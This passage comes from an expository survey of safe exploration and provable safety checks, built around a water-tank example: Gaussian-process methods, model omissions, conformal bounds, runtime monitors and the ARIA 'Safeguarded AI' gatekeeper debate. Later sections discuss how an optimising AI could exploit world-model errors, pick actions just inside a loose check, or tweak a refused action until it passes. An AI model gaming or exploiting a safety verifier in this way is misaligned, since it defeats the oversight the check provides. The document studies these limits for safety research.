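SEO is designed to minimise exploration cost, so its cost is much lower, but it isn't guaranteed to find a path when one exists.

GoOSE needed fewer samples in experiments, but its theoretical limit on the number of measurements still allows for exploring the whole reachable region, which some goals may require. The experiments also didn't follow the theory exactly, so the safety theorem doesn't cover them. Turchetta and colleagues used a fixed multiplier for the width of the confidence intervals, and judged safety from the intervals without a slope limit because the slope of an unknown function is hard to estimate.

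GoOSE also assumes that every move takes the robot to the intended square. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends it to robots that may skid. The method assumes the probabilities of skidding are known, and it counts a state as safe only if the robot can reach it and return without risking an unsafe state on the way. In the main simulation, each move went as intended only 35 percent of the time and otherwise ended on one of two neighbouring diagonal squares. Over 80 trials in eight environments, the robot always reached its goal without entering an unsafe state. A modified GoOSE, which checked the next intended square but ignored skidding, succeeded in 35 percent of trials and entered an unsafe state in the rest.

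A second version, for continuous positions, did produce violations, mainly because the Gaussian process had poorly chosen settings. Shinde and colleagues also tried shrinking the confidence intervals slightly whenever the robot ran out of new places to explore. With this change, the robot reached its goal more often but was less safe.

Other recent work still explores without a goal. In *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026), the controller chooses the trajectories with the greatest model uncertainty among those that meet its safety constraints.

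### Gaps that exploration cannot cross

Suppose the operator wants to run the pump at speed 14. The vibration there is only 6, but small steps from speed 2 never get past speed 8. Sui and colleagues define the reachable set as everything that repeated small steps from the starting set could prove safe, and point out that no algorithm with the same information can prove anything outside it safe. *BOATS* (2024), on the control of thermoacoustics, shows this limit in a test with two safe regions, from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15. The best setting is 14, but SafeOpt never reaches it from the lower region.

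Noise can stop the engineers even if every speed in the gap is safe. Suppose the resonance is weaker, so the vibration peaks at 9.8 at speed 7.8 and every speed is safe. With exact readings, the engineers can prove in 14 tests that speed 14 is safe, with seven of those tests between speeds 7 and 9. But if noise always leaves the upper bound 0.5 above the true vibration, the bound reaches 10 at speed 7.5, and they can't test any higher speed.

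One solution is to intervene during the experiment. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) do this for robots in *GoSafe*. Their algorithm first explores as SafeOpt does, then learns for which starting positions it can keep the robot safe, and with which controller. After that, it can try an unproved controller anywhere in the range of settings. If the robot reaches the edge of the positions it can recover from, a backup controller takes over. They tested the method on a physical pendulum that a rotating arm swings and balances. Intervention works only if harm develops slowly enough to interrupt. An operator may be able to stop a pump as vibration builds up, but can't call back a confidential file that an AI agent has already sent.

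### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

If the engineers assume that the vibration changes by at most 0.5 per unit of speed, the reading of 4 at speed 2 seems to prove that every speed up to 14 is safe, including speed 9, where the vibration is 11. If they assume a slope limit of 12 instead, the same reading allows a step of only half a unit, so they can never leave speed 2 on a dial that moves in whole units.

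SafeOpt makes a further assumption when it calculates its confidence intervals. The user has to supply an upper bound on the function's norm, a number that measures how much the function varies relative to what the Gaussian process expects. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation they knew of replaced the theoretical formula with a rule of thumb. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial function with each of three choices:

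| How the intervals were set | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 2,862 |
| Formula, with a norm that was too low | 1,338 |
| Formula, with the true norm | 0 |

The two runs that used the formula had a permitted failure rate of 1 percent. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) identifies no way to derive a norm bound from what engineers normally know about a system, and a very generous bound can make the intervals so wide that exploration stops. The paper concludes that algorithms of this type can't currently guarantee safety in practice while they depend on such a bound.

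Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, LoSBO, judges safety using only a slope limit L and a limit E on the measurement error. A new setting passes if a reading, plus E, plus L times the distance from the measured setting to the new one, is within the harm limit. The Gaussian process still chooses where to measure, but its errors can't make an unsafe setting pass. LoSBO explored well in their tests, but it lacks SafeOpt's guarantee about how much of the safe region it will explore.

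Other researchers estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this separately for different parts of the range, so that it can take larger steps where the function is smoother. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that its algorithm is safe with high probability. It also notes that slope limits are about as hard to estimate as norms. Fiedler and colleagues object more fundamentally that the measurements used to estimate the slope must themselves be safe, which was the original problem.

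### Simulators and smaller tests

Engineers can also gather evidence without taking the dangerous action. They can try any pump speed in a simulator without risk, and Baumann and colleagues note that robot designers often get their safe starting settings this way. However, a simulator that leaves out the resonance would wrongly show speed 9 to be safe. Shinde and colleagues observe that many methods for safe learning already depend on a fairly accurate simulator, which may not exist for an unfamiliar environment.

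Trying a smaller version of the action first can also help. In the original water tank, the level starts at 60 centimetres or less, and the crude calculation allows it to rise by up to 4 centimetres a minute. A 10-minute run can't be approved on that basis, because the level could reach 100 centimetres and the limit is 85. A one-minute run can be, because it takes the level to at most 64. During that minute, the water rises by 2 centimetres. If the rates stay constant, as the world model assumes, a 10-minute run will add 20 centimetres and the level will reach at most 80, so the action passes.

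Any error in the short test also grows tenfold in the bound. If the measured rise could be off by half a centimetre, the bound is 60 + 10 × 2.5 = 85, and the action only just passes. A one-minute test also won't reveal a drain that clogs after five minutes.

### Learning by watching

The remaining option is to use data collected without risk, such as records of other pumps. Turchetta and colleagues tuned their model of each Mars site with 1,000 measurements of the terrain, which they suggest could come from satellite images. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail bounds harm using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, and it doesn't require the AI system to try anything dangerous.

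The guardrail is like a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. A majority vote can be wrong, but the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is never below the true probability. To choose which theories to consider, the guardrail ranks them by posterior probability, the weight each has given the data. A theory stays in the plausible set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it.

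If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof is similar to the argument about the gambler who bets on a failure rate. The inverse of the true theory's weight doesn't grow on average, so the chance that the weight ever falls below one twentieth of its starting value is at most 1 in 20. The bound therefore holds at all times and for every action, even if the kind of data changes.

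The true theory must be among the candidates, and the user needs a lower bound on its prior weight to choose α. The theories must also form a finite or infinite list, and the calculated weights must be accurate.

Before any data arrive, the guardrail can be extremely cautious. Suppose there are 1,024 theories with equal weights and δ is 5 percent. Then α must be below 0.05/1,024, about 1 in 20,000, and every theory is in the plausible set. If even one predicts certain harm, the bound is 100 percent.

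Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler bound. It multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm that theory predicts, takes the highest result, and divides it by δ times the true theory's prior weight. In this example, a single theory that predicts harm with certainty makes the bound 1/0.05 = 20, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

How quickly the caution fades depends on how well the data distinguish the theories. Suppose only the true theory and one pessimistic theory still have much weight, and each observation is twice as likely under the true one. The pessimistic theory drops out after 15 observations. But if the two theories disagree only about speeds that no pump in the records has run at, every observation is equally likely under both. Their relative weights never change, and the guardrail keeps blocking those speeds however many such records it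 receives.

For independent observations from an unchanging source, Bengio and colleagues prove that the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm eventually gives a valid bound, without any choice of α. They don't say how much data that takes, so a user can't tell when the bound becomes reliable. An agent's own observations usually aren't independent, because what it learns changes what it does next. Their experiment with the exploding gambling machine didn't test the guardrail on data gathered only by watching, because the agent learned from its own plays.

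Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting overcaution with a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. If an experienced operator has already run the pump at speed 14, the records would include a speed that the AI system could not have tried itself.

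## Errors that refinement does not find

In every method so far, someone refines the calculation or gathers more evidence only after the check blocks an action. When the check passes an action, the pump starts and nobody looks at the model again. People therefore tend to correct a model that is too cautious, but one that is too permissive can stay wrong until the tank floods.

The rule for choosing experiments has the same bias. It scores an experiment by the chance that the result turns a refusal into a pass, so testing an action that has already passed scores zero.

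### A second inlet

Suppose the tank has a second inlet that the engineers forgot. It opens whenever the pump runs and adds 1 centimetre a minute. After ten minutes the water stands at 70 + 20s centimetres instead of 60 + 20s. At full pressure it reaches 90 centimetres, which is above the limit of 85.

The world model doesn't contain this inlet. Refinement lowers the bound from 100 centimetres to 80, as before, and the check passes the run. That verdict is correct given the model, since 80 centimetres is exactly the worst level the model allows. More refinement would not change it, because no step of refinement compares the model with the actual tank.

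The crude bound of 100 centimetres was above the true level of 90, so it happened to hold despite the missing inlet. The refined bound did not. Loose bounds are still a poor defence against such errors. With a limit of 105 centimetres, the crude check would pass a tank whose hidden inlet adds 3 centimetres a minute and raises the water to 110.

Suppose the model has the opposite error and includes an inlet that the owners sealed years ago. The refined bound is 90, and the check refuses every ten-minute run. The operator loses $1,000 each time, so someone will soon inspect the pipe.

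### Unknown values and missing effects

The model has a symbol for the unknown pressure, s, with a range from 0 to 1 that a calculation can split and a gauge can narrow. The second inlet has no symbol in the model, so there is no range to split and no way to calculate how useful measuring it would be. A range in the model can also be wrong. If the pressure can reach 1.3, the water can reach 86 centimetres even without a second inlet.

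Neural world models learned from recorded data leave out whatever the data lack or the training ignores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that a model that predicts rewards can fail to distinguish two situations that differ in something an agent needs to know to choose a safe action. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car that has to avoid two regions, one of which it never enters in the training data. When they ran the learned model forward along a path into that region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe position elsewhere.

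Engineers deliberately keep some assumptions outside the model. For example, a self-driving car may have passed its tests only for good visibility. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that such a system must keep checking on the road whether its assumptions still hold.

### A wall that random tests miss

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, studied how often an ordinary acceptance test fails to detect an omission. The world models are short programs that predict the next state of a simulated machine. The test runs the machine N times with random actions and accepts the program if it predicts every step to within a small tolerance.

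The main example is a cart on a track. It starts near position 0, and each run lasts 80 steps. The cart earns a small reward at the far left and a larger one at the far right, but a wall blocks the way to the right and brings it to a complete stop. The program under test leaves out the wall and is exact everywhere else.

If a random run hits the wall with probability r, the chance that N independent runs all miss it is

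(1 − r)ᴺ.

A planner then uses the accepted program to steer the cart. At each step it simulates many sequences of pushes, applies the first push of the best one and plans again. With the correct program, the planner steers left and scores 17.77. If the program omits the wall, the planner steers right and the cart stays pinned against the wall for the rest of the run.

| Wall position | Random runs that hit the wall | Chance that 40 runs miss it | Chance that 80 runs miss it | Planner's score without the wall in the program |
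|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | Under 0.001% | About 0 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 3% | About 0 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 40% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 82% | 0.94 |

The planner drove the cart into the wall in every run, at every wall position. Random actions rarely take the cart that far, but the planner heads straight for the wall because the program predicts a large reward behind it. Wang and colleagues describe the general problem that a planner optimising over a model tends to pick actions whose outcomes the model predicts too favourably. Random pushing scored 0.53 on average, more than the planner did at most wall positions, though a few lucky runs account for most of that average.

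Aguilar Martín checked the formula by simulating 300 acceptance tests of 40 runs each, with the wall at 8. The program passed 66.7 percent of them, and the formula, using a separate estimate of r, predicted 66.2 percent. A stricter tolerance made no difference, because the program makes no error until the cart touches the wall and is badly wrong after that.

A large error can't stay hidden in this way if the true dynamics and the model are both smooth. If each changes by at most L per unit of distance and they differ by η at one point, they differ by more than ε everywhere within a distance of (η − ε)/(2L) of that point, so the error covers a region that random runs can find. This argument doesn't apply to a wall that cuts the speed to zero at once, because no finite L holds there. Aguilar Martín found that the 40-run test can rule out an error as large as the wall's for smooth models with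 L up to 5.77, but only in a region that contained 1.9 percent of the states the misled planner queried.

The formula also requires r, which nobody knows for an effect they have left out of the model. From 40 runs without a wrong prediction, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that random runs trigger any missing effect less than about 7 percent of the time. By the rule of three, ruling out a wall that random runs hit as rarely as the one at position 10 would take more than 1,200 runs without a wrong prediction.

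### Programs written by language models

In a second set of experiments, language models wrote the programs. Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini a description of the cart that left out the wall, along with data from 40 random runs. If a program failed on any of those runs, the model received the failures and tried again.

This loop resembles counterexample-guided refinement, but it gets its counterexamples from random runs instead of from a search of the whole simplified model for paths to harm. If it finds no counterexample, that may be only because the effect did not come up in 40 runs.

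With the wall at 8, the formula predicts that 63 percent of samples contain no collision. In the experiment, 20 of 40 samples contained none, which is within sampling error. The models wrote 30 programs from those 20 samples, since both models worked on some of the same ones. All 30 passed the test without a wall, and the planner got stuck every time. In the main comparison, 10 of the 20 samples contained a collision. Both models worked out the exact rule from each of the ten, so the loop repaired the program whenever it had a counterexample.

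In another simulated world, an object moving in a plane sticks to circular patches. The models never recovered this harder shape in 156 attempts, although every sample contained at least one contact. They usually wrote a simpler rule, such as a straight boundary. On the two main versions of the task, the test rejected all 76 of these wrong programs because their samples contained evidence against them.

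Testing on new data helps somewhat. Across all the experiments, 650 programs passed on the runs they had learned from, and 40 of them failed when tested on 40 new runs. But the wall still has to turn up in one of the two samples. If r is the chance that it turns up in a single run, the chance that it appears in neither sample is (1 − r)⁸⁰, which is 40 percent with the wall at 8.

Aguilar Martín built the three simulated machines to exhibit this problem, so the results don't show how common it is elsewhere. The main simulations have no noise, and the error leads to lost reward instead of harm. The size of the loss also depends on the planner. A second planning method lost almost no reward because it rarely searched far enough to simulate reaching the wall, but it would also miss real rewards at that distance.

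### Error bounds from held-out data

Conformal prediction can bound a model's errors even when their causes are unknown. Engineers test the model on data it was not trained on and record the size of each error. With 99 such errors, the next error will be no larger than the 95th smallest with probability at least 95 percent. But this holds only if the new error is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely.

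*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for robots that plan from camera images. One neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and another predicts how an action changes that list. Held-out data give a bound on the second network's error at each step. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that stays safe for every error within the bounds and keeps the robot in situations like those in the data.

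Each step in a run of T steps is allowed a risk of δ/T, which limits the risk that any error in the run exceeds its bound to at most δ. If δ is 5 percent and T is 50, each step is allowed 0.1 percent, which requires at least 999 held-out transitions. With fewer, the formula makes the bound infinite, and the planner can't prove anything safe.

The table shows two of the paper's simulated tasks. In one, a robot moves a cube and must keep its gripper below 9 centimetres. In the other, two arms move a rope past an obstacle. Each method was tested on about 35 combinations of start and goal.

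| Method | Cube: safe | Cube: safe and reached goal | Rope: safe | Rope: safe and reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with error bounds | 94% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Same planner without error bounds | 31% | 28% | 69% | 61% |
| Earlier learned safety filter | 0% | 0% | 37% | 37% |
| Planner with no safety constraint | 0% | 0% | 54% | 54% |

The error bounds prevented most of the violations, but the planner reached the goal slightly less often. On the rope task, the planner with bounds reached the goal in 89 percent of runs, counting unsafe runs, while the planner with no safety constraint reached it in all of them.

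The guarantee assumes that errors during use are exchangeable with those in the held-out data. Nath and colleagues try to make this plausible by collecting data from runs with varied starts and goals. But a planner chooses its own actions and may reach states that are missing from the data. If none of the cart's held-out runs touch the wall, every recorded error of the program that omits the wall is zero, and so is the calibrated bound. At the wall, the program's predicted state is off by about 4.2 units. Aguilar Martín argues that a conformal guarantee would be correct for runs like those in the data but wouldn't cover the states the planner queries.

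### Comparing predictions with observations

A check can also continue after it has passed an action. With the forgotten inlet, the water rises by 3 centimetres in the first minute, but the model predicts 2. A monitor that detects the difference can stop the pump with the water at 63 centimetres or lower, long before it reaches 85.

Seo and colleagues detect a learned model's unreliable predictions by training several networks to make the same prediction and treating situations where they disagree as unsafe. They use held-out data to set the disagreement threshold so that at least a chosen share of familiar situations stays below it. This guarantee limits false alarms, but it doesn't cover how many unfamiliar dangers the method will catch, because nobody has examples of those to calibrate on.

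Networks that learned from the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement hardly changed inside the zone, and the car crashed. A car whose filter only compared its own safety estimates with one another also crashed, because those estimates came from the same wrong model.

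Their own filter measures the prediction error directly, by comparing the state the model predicted with the state inferred from the latest camera image at every step. It draws a circle of possible states around the next prediction and widens the circle after an inferred state falls outside it. If the lowest safety score of any state in the circle is too low, a backup controller takes over. In the slippery zone the error rose at once, and the car steered away in time.

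The method also has a weak conformal guarantee. It limits how often the error falls outside the circle, but doesn't bound the probability of harm. With the settings used for the simulated robot arm, the limit is a fraction 0.3 + 17/T of a run's T steps, which is 47 percent for a run of 100 steps. The guarantee also requires the run to be exchangeable with earlier recorded ones, which can fail when the backup controller does things that no recorded run contains.

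The filter did better in the experiments than this suggests. Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, with 480 runs in total. When the camera images were ten steps out of date, their filter saved twice as many of the failing runs as the best rival. In a simulated task with a fragile vase, the disagreement method had the fewest failures once the model no longer matched the robot, but it often left the task unfinished. Their filter completed the most tasks, though it also left more unfinished as the mismatch grew.

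Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter is reactive and offers no formal guarantee of safety. It works when a prediction error appears before the harm, as with rising water. The cart gives no such warning, because every prediction is exact until the collision. Aguilar Martín tried a planner that remembers where a prediction failed and rejects plans that pass through that place. One collision fixed its behaviour on the cart, but with circular patches the planner stayed stuck in 7 of 20 runs at the hardest setting. Learning from the first collision also doesn't help when that collision is the accident to be prevented.

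### An allowance for what the model leaves out

If a missing effect gives no warning, the bound has to allow for it from the start. One way is to add a remainder term, an allowance for anything the model doesn't describe. For the tank, the term could be an unexplained inflow that raises the level by up to u centimetres a minute. The worst-case level after ten minutes is then 80 + 10u centimetres.

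If u has no upper limit, the level has none either, and the check rejects every run. Someone therefore has to choose a value for u, perhaps based on the maximum flow the supply main could deliver. The guarantee covers the forgotten inlet only if u is at least 1.

| Allowance u (cm per minute) | Worst level after 10 minutes (cm) | Verdict with a limit of 85 | Longest run that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
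| 0 | 80 | Pass | 12.5 minutes |
| 0.5 | 85 | Pass | 10 minutes |
| 1 | 90 | Refuse | 8.3 minutes |
| 2 | 100 | Refuse | 6.25 minutes |

With an allowance of 2 centimetres a minute, the bound returns to 100, its value before refinement. The earlier bound was too high because of approximation error, which a better calculation removed. The new bound is the exact worst case of a model that allows for its own possible omissions, so further computation cannot lower it. If the tank has no second inlet, the check rejects a safe run.

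Dalrymple and colleagues add a remainder term to the model's predicted probability of harm, assuming that the model fails with probability at most ε at each step. If ε is one in a thousand and the limit on harm is 5 percent, this term alone uses up the limit after 51 steps, even if the model predicts no harm.

Safeguards that don't depend on the model avoid the problem of choosing u, but they can also intervene when there is no danger. A float switch that stops the pump at 75 centimetres works even if the engineers left something out of the model, provided the water stops rising when the pump stops. But it also cuts short runs that would have ended harmlessly at 78. Aguilar Martín makes the same point about verified backup controllers, whose caution has drawbacks for users whether or not the model has a gap.

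Only evidence can justify a smaller allowance. If the one-minute trial run is accurate to a tenth of a centimetre, the engineers can set u to 0.1 for every effect already acting in that minute, and the bound falls to 81. The trial run won't reveal an inlet that opens only when the water passes 70 centimetres.

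## Can targeted refinement serve a general AI system?

So far, engineers knew what they wanted to check and could build a world model around it. A general AI system might repair a program, order chemicals and advise a patient, and nobody can list its actions in advance. Its safety check would have to start from a crude model of a large part of the world and add detail as each proposed action requires it. Researchers disagree about whether this could work.

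### The case for it

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), proposes a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits, after checking a proof that the risk of harm is low enough.

Supporters argue that the world model needs only as much detail as the safety specification requires. In an online debate about the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, a defender pointed out that engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate. Cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without modelling the people who use it. Rules such as "the AI system never copies itself to an external computer" might also require little detail in the world model.

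Precision can also vary within one model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide. Level 1 is a black-box simulator trained on data, level 3 is a causal model fully audited by human experts, and level 4 is a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. A check could combine a strict model of a robot's sensors with a looser one of the people around the robot.

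Supporters accept that a tighter bound takes more computing. But a check can calculate a sound bound in finite time even if the world model has infinitely many states. If the bound is too loose, the check may refuse a safe action, and people lose the benefit but aren't harmed. This assumes that doing nothing is safe. An AI system that already balances a power grid can't just stop, so Dalrymple wants a backup controller to take over when verification fails. The backup would perform less well but have stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations.

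The plan can tolerate many refusals. Dalrymple used a simple game-theory model to estimate when rival AI developers would agree to use only verified systems. Under his assumptions, agreement becomes possible if verified systems deliver more than about 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI while the work continues, and if the work takes less than 15 years.

Supporters also expect AI to do much of the work. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking one is easier. Dalrymple would let powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands search for proofs, and have a small, formally verified program check them. In the tank example with a limit of 81 centimetres, branch and bound computed 11 bounds to find six cells that prove the action safe. A checker given those six cells only has to compute six bounds and confirm that the cells cover the whole pressure range. It rejects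 a faulty proof whether the AI system made a mistake or tried to cheat.

Good guesses shorten the search for a proof, but they don't necessarily shorten the proof itself. With a limit of 81 centimetres, the flat tank needs 32 cells no matter who proposes them, unless the AI system notices that the same pressure drives both inflow and outflow. For neural networks in general, some safe cases probably have no short proof, because otherwise a conjecture that most computer scientists believe would be false.

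### Refining a model part by part

Dalrymple's plan has to handle models with infinitely many states. He proposes using induction and splitting the possibilities into finitely many cases, each covering a bounded region that a method such as branch and bound can settle. If one case fails, the check can refine that case and keep the proofs of the others.

A large system also has natural parts, such as pumps, pipes and tanks. Assume-guarantee reasoning gives each part a contract of the form "if my surroundings do this, I will do that". For the water tank, two contracts are enough:

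- **Pipes:** if the pressure is between 0 and 1, inflow exceeds outflow by at most 2 centimetres a minute.
- **Tank:** if inflow exceeds outflow by at most 2 centimetres a minute and the water starts at 60 centimetres or lower, the level after ten minutes is at most 80.

The pipes' contract guarantees what the tank's contract assumes, so together they prove that the pump run is safe. Whoever checks the tank's contract doesn't need to know about the pressure. If engineers replace the pump, they have to recheck only the pipes.

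Checking each part of a system against its own contract can cover far fewer states than checking the whole system at once, and the difference grows quickly with the number of parts. Ten parts with 1,000 states each have up to 10³⁰ combinations of states, but checking them separately covers only 10,000 states in total if the contracts are simple.

The contracts have to contain the right facts. Suppose the pipes guarantee only that inflow is at most 5 and outflow is at least 1. The bound on the final level is then 100 centimetres again. Strengthening the pipes' contract fixes this without changing the rest of the model, but someone still has to find the link between inflow and outflow. Choosing a contract is much like choosing a predicate in counterexample-guided refinement, and a poor choice causes the same problems.

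Parts that depend on each other need more care. Suppose a controller stops the pump when a sensor reads 75 centimetres, and the sensor works only while the water is below 85. The controller keeps the water low if the sensor works, and the sensor works if the water is low. Both statements would also be true if the sensor and the controller both failed, so they don't prove that the water stays low. The argument becomes valid when it follows events in order. The water starts at 60 centimetres or lower, so the sensor works at first. If everything has worked up to a given minute, the controller keeps the water low for the next minute, which keeps the sensor working.

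The general version of this problem is to derive the safety of a whole system from proofs about its components. Dalrymple listed it as an open question for the mixed models he had in mind.

### The case against it

A sceptic in the debate about Dalrymple and colleagues' work replied that predicting the few quantities that matter for safety may be as hard as predicting everything else, because almost anything can influence them. Suppose an AI system writes software that must have no exploitable security holes. If the world model can't distinguish safe code from code with a hidden hole, the check has to treat every program as possibly unsafe and block it. The sceptic thought a model that could tell the difference would need nearly as much intelligence as the AI system itself.

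The sceptic also pointed out that ordinary tools can already verify bridges and some software. A world model is useful only if it extends what people can check, and that may require a very capable model. The defender's example was a detailed model of the human body, which might show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. Such a model would need to cover one subject deeply, unlike a language model, which covers many subjects in less depth. Nobody has built one, though the defender thought AI tools might make it possible fairly soon.

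Uncertainty about which model is right also causes a problem, because the sceptic doubted that a check could ever allow anything if it had to bound the harm under a million rival models. Whether it can depends on how often the models disagree about the harm. If each model independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly predicting harm from a safe action, the action passes 37 percent of the time with 1,000 models and almost never with a million.

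However, rival models aren't independent, and they may agree on the relevant point even if they agree on little else. The defender gave the example of a building chosen at random. Any particular floor plan is extremely unlikely, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof. If a safety rule depends only on the roof, considering a million possible floor plans makes it no more restrictive than considering one.

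Rules about health and social life usually depend on facts that are hard to establish with certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells. They also discuss a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether a piece of advice does harm may depend on many different facts about the world. Refinement is difficult in such cases because the refinement loop identifies the details that matter by replaying a path to harm in the full model, and nobody has a full model of a patient's life.

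Evidence can also be slow to arrive. Suppose a side effect takes five years to appear. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients without the side effect, and doctors would have to follow each one for five years. Spending more to enroll extra patients wouldn't shorten the wait.

Dalrymple took such problems into account when he described suitable first applications. He wanted to avoid areas that lack a solid scientific consensus or are difficult to measure in detail, and outcomes that depend too strongly on small initial differences. He wanted the difficulty to come from the number of components, as in balancing an electricity grid, one of his examples.

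Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system could seriously threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if this is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But a planner can correct mistakes along the way and needs only one route that works, whereas a safety check has to bound every route to harm, usually before the action starts. So an AI system might be able to carry out plans in a world that nobody can model well enough to prove those plans safe.

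### Do different actions need the same details?

Targeted refinement may be practical for one action but not for thousands. Suppose the check has to refine 5 percent of the model for each action and keeps every refinement. If each action needs a random 5 percent, the share refined after n actions is on average 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 95 percent after 60 actions. If every action needs the same 5 percent, the share stays at 5 percent.

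Real actions probably fall in between. The last column of the table assumes that every action needs the same 4 percent of the model, plus a random 1 percent from the rest.

| Actions so far | Random 5% each time | Same 5% each time | Same 4% plus a random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% | 14% |
| 60 | 95% | 5% | 49% |
| 300 | Nearly 100% | 5% | 96% |

Even when most of the details are shared between actions, the few new ones each action requires eventually add up to nearly the whole model. The overlap delays this from about 60 actions to about 300.

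The total computing time matters as well as the percentage of cells refined. The flat function with ten uncertain quantities and a margin of 0.01 needed 10²⁰ cells. At a billion cells per second, refining even 5 percent of them would take more than 150 years. If each action needs only one cell in a billion, refining its cells takes 100 seconds, and it would take about three billion actions to refine 95 percent of the model. If no two actions needed the same cells, a thousand actions would take 28 hours and a million would take more than three years. A general AI system with many copies running at once could propose a million actions quickly, so even a short computation per action can be too much unless many computers share the work or the actions need some of the same cells.

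The choice of refinement also affects how much the check can reuse. Suppose the check has approved a 10-minute run with a limit of 85 centimetres, and the operator then asks for a 12-minute run. If the check approved the first run by dividing the pressure range into three cells, only one of those cells passes for the longer run, and the new proof needs seven cells. If it instead linked inflow to outflow, the bound for a run of t minutes is 60 + 2t centimetres, so the same link settles the verdict for a run of any length.

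Most experiments on refinement test one question about one system, so they don't measure how much the refinements needed for different actions overlap. Device drivers are a favourable case because the same rules about locks apply to many of them. A company could create similar conditions by giving a general AI system a narrow job, since the check can reuse more refinements when the system's tasks have more in common.

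### Proposals close to the limit

The amount of work a proof takes depends on the margin, and an AI system that tries to achieve as much as possible tends to choose actions with small margins. Suppose an AI system controls the pump of the flat tank, where the water always starts at 60 centimetres, rises by 2 centimetres a minute and must not exceed 85 centimetres. The system's reward increases with the amount of water it adds, so the best safe run lasts 12.5 minutes and leaves no margin.

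| Run (minutes) | Final level (cm) | Margin (cm) | Cells needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 5 | 4 |
| 12 | 84 | 1 | 32 |
| 12.4 | 84.8 | 0.2 | 128 |
| 12.49 | 84.98 | 0.02 | 2,048 |
| 12.5 | 85 | 0 | No number is enough |

Extending the run from 12.4 to 12.49 minutes adds less than 2 millimetres of water but requires 16 times as many cells. With ten uncertain quantities, the computing required would rise far more steeply. Tests on ordinary actions would therefore underestimate the computing the check needs for a strong optimiser's proposals.

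A strong optimiser may also exploit errors in the world model, as the planner did when it steered the cart into a wall missing from its program. In the debate about Dalrymple and colleagues' work, the defender acknowledged this risk with a chess example. An AI system could learn a model of the rules more easily than it could learn to play well, and a verifier could then prove that a chess program can't lose within a certain number of moves. But if the learned rules contain mistakes, the chess program might exploit them. The defender suggested comparing the model's predictions with the actual game and shutting the chess program down at the first contradiction.

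The pump example changes if the AI system has to satisfy the check instead of the true limit. With the pressure range cut into n equal cells, the bound for a run of t minutes is 60 + 2t × (1 + 1/n) centimetres. If the check always uses one cell, the longest run that passes is 6.25 minutes. With four cells, it is 10 minutes, and with 32 cells, it is about 12.1. An AI system that knows the bound can choose the longest run that passes, so no further refinement is needed. With four cells, that run still adds 80 percent as much water as the best safe run.

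### Changing the action

When a check refuses an action, the AI system can propose a slightly different one. For example, the agent's transfer of two merged files had a worst-case leak probability of 30 percent, which was too high for the firm. If the agent leaves out the second file, data can leak only if the tool that removes sensitive data fails, so the worst case falls to 10 percent and the transfer passes. Nobody has to find out how the risks are related, but the outsider doesn't get the second file.

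Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, automated a similar approach for controllers of machines. Their controllers divide a machine's possible states into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. The verifier calculates boxes that together contain every state the machine could reach at each step. If the machine could enter an unsafe region from one of the boxes, the method, ReachECO, works as follows:

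1. Look for a different action in that cell from which the machine can continue safely.
2. If there is none, go back one step and look for a different action there. It now has to keep the machine safe for one step longer.
3. Continue until every failure has a safe alternative. If the search reaches the start without finding one, return "unknown".
4. Combine the changes, resolve any conflicts between them, and resume the verification from the earliest step they affect.

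A repair may have to go back to earlier states because the mistake may come long before the harm. If a car approaches an obstacle so fast that braking can no longer prevent a collision, the controller has to be changed to slow down earlier. Retraining the whole controller might fix this but introduce new failures elsewhere. ReachECO changes the controller only in the cells it repairs.

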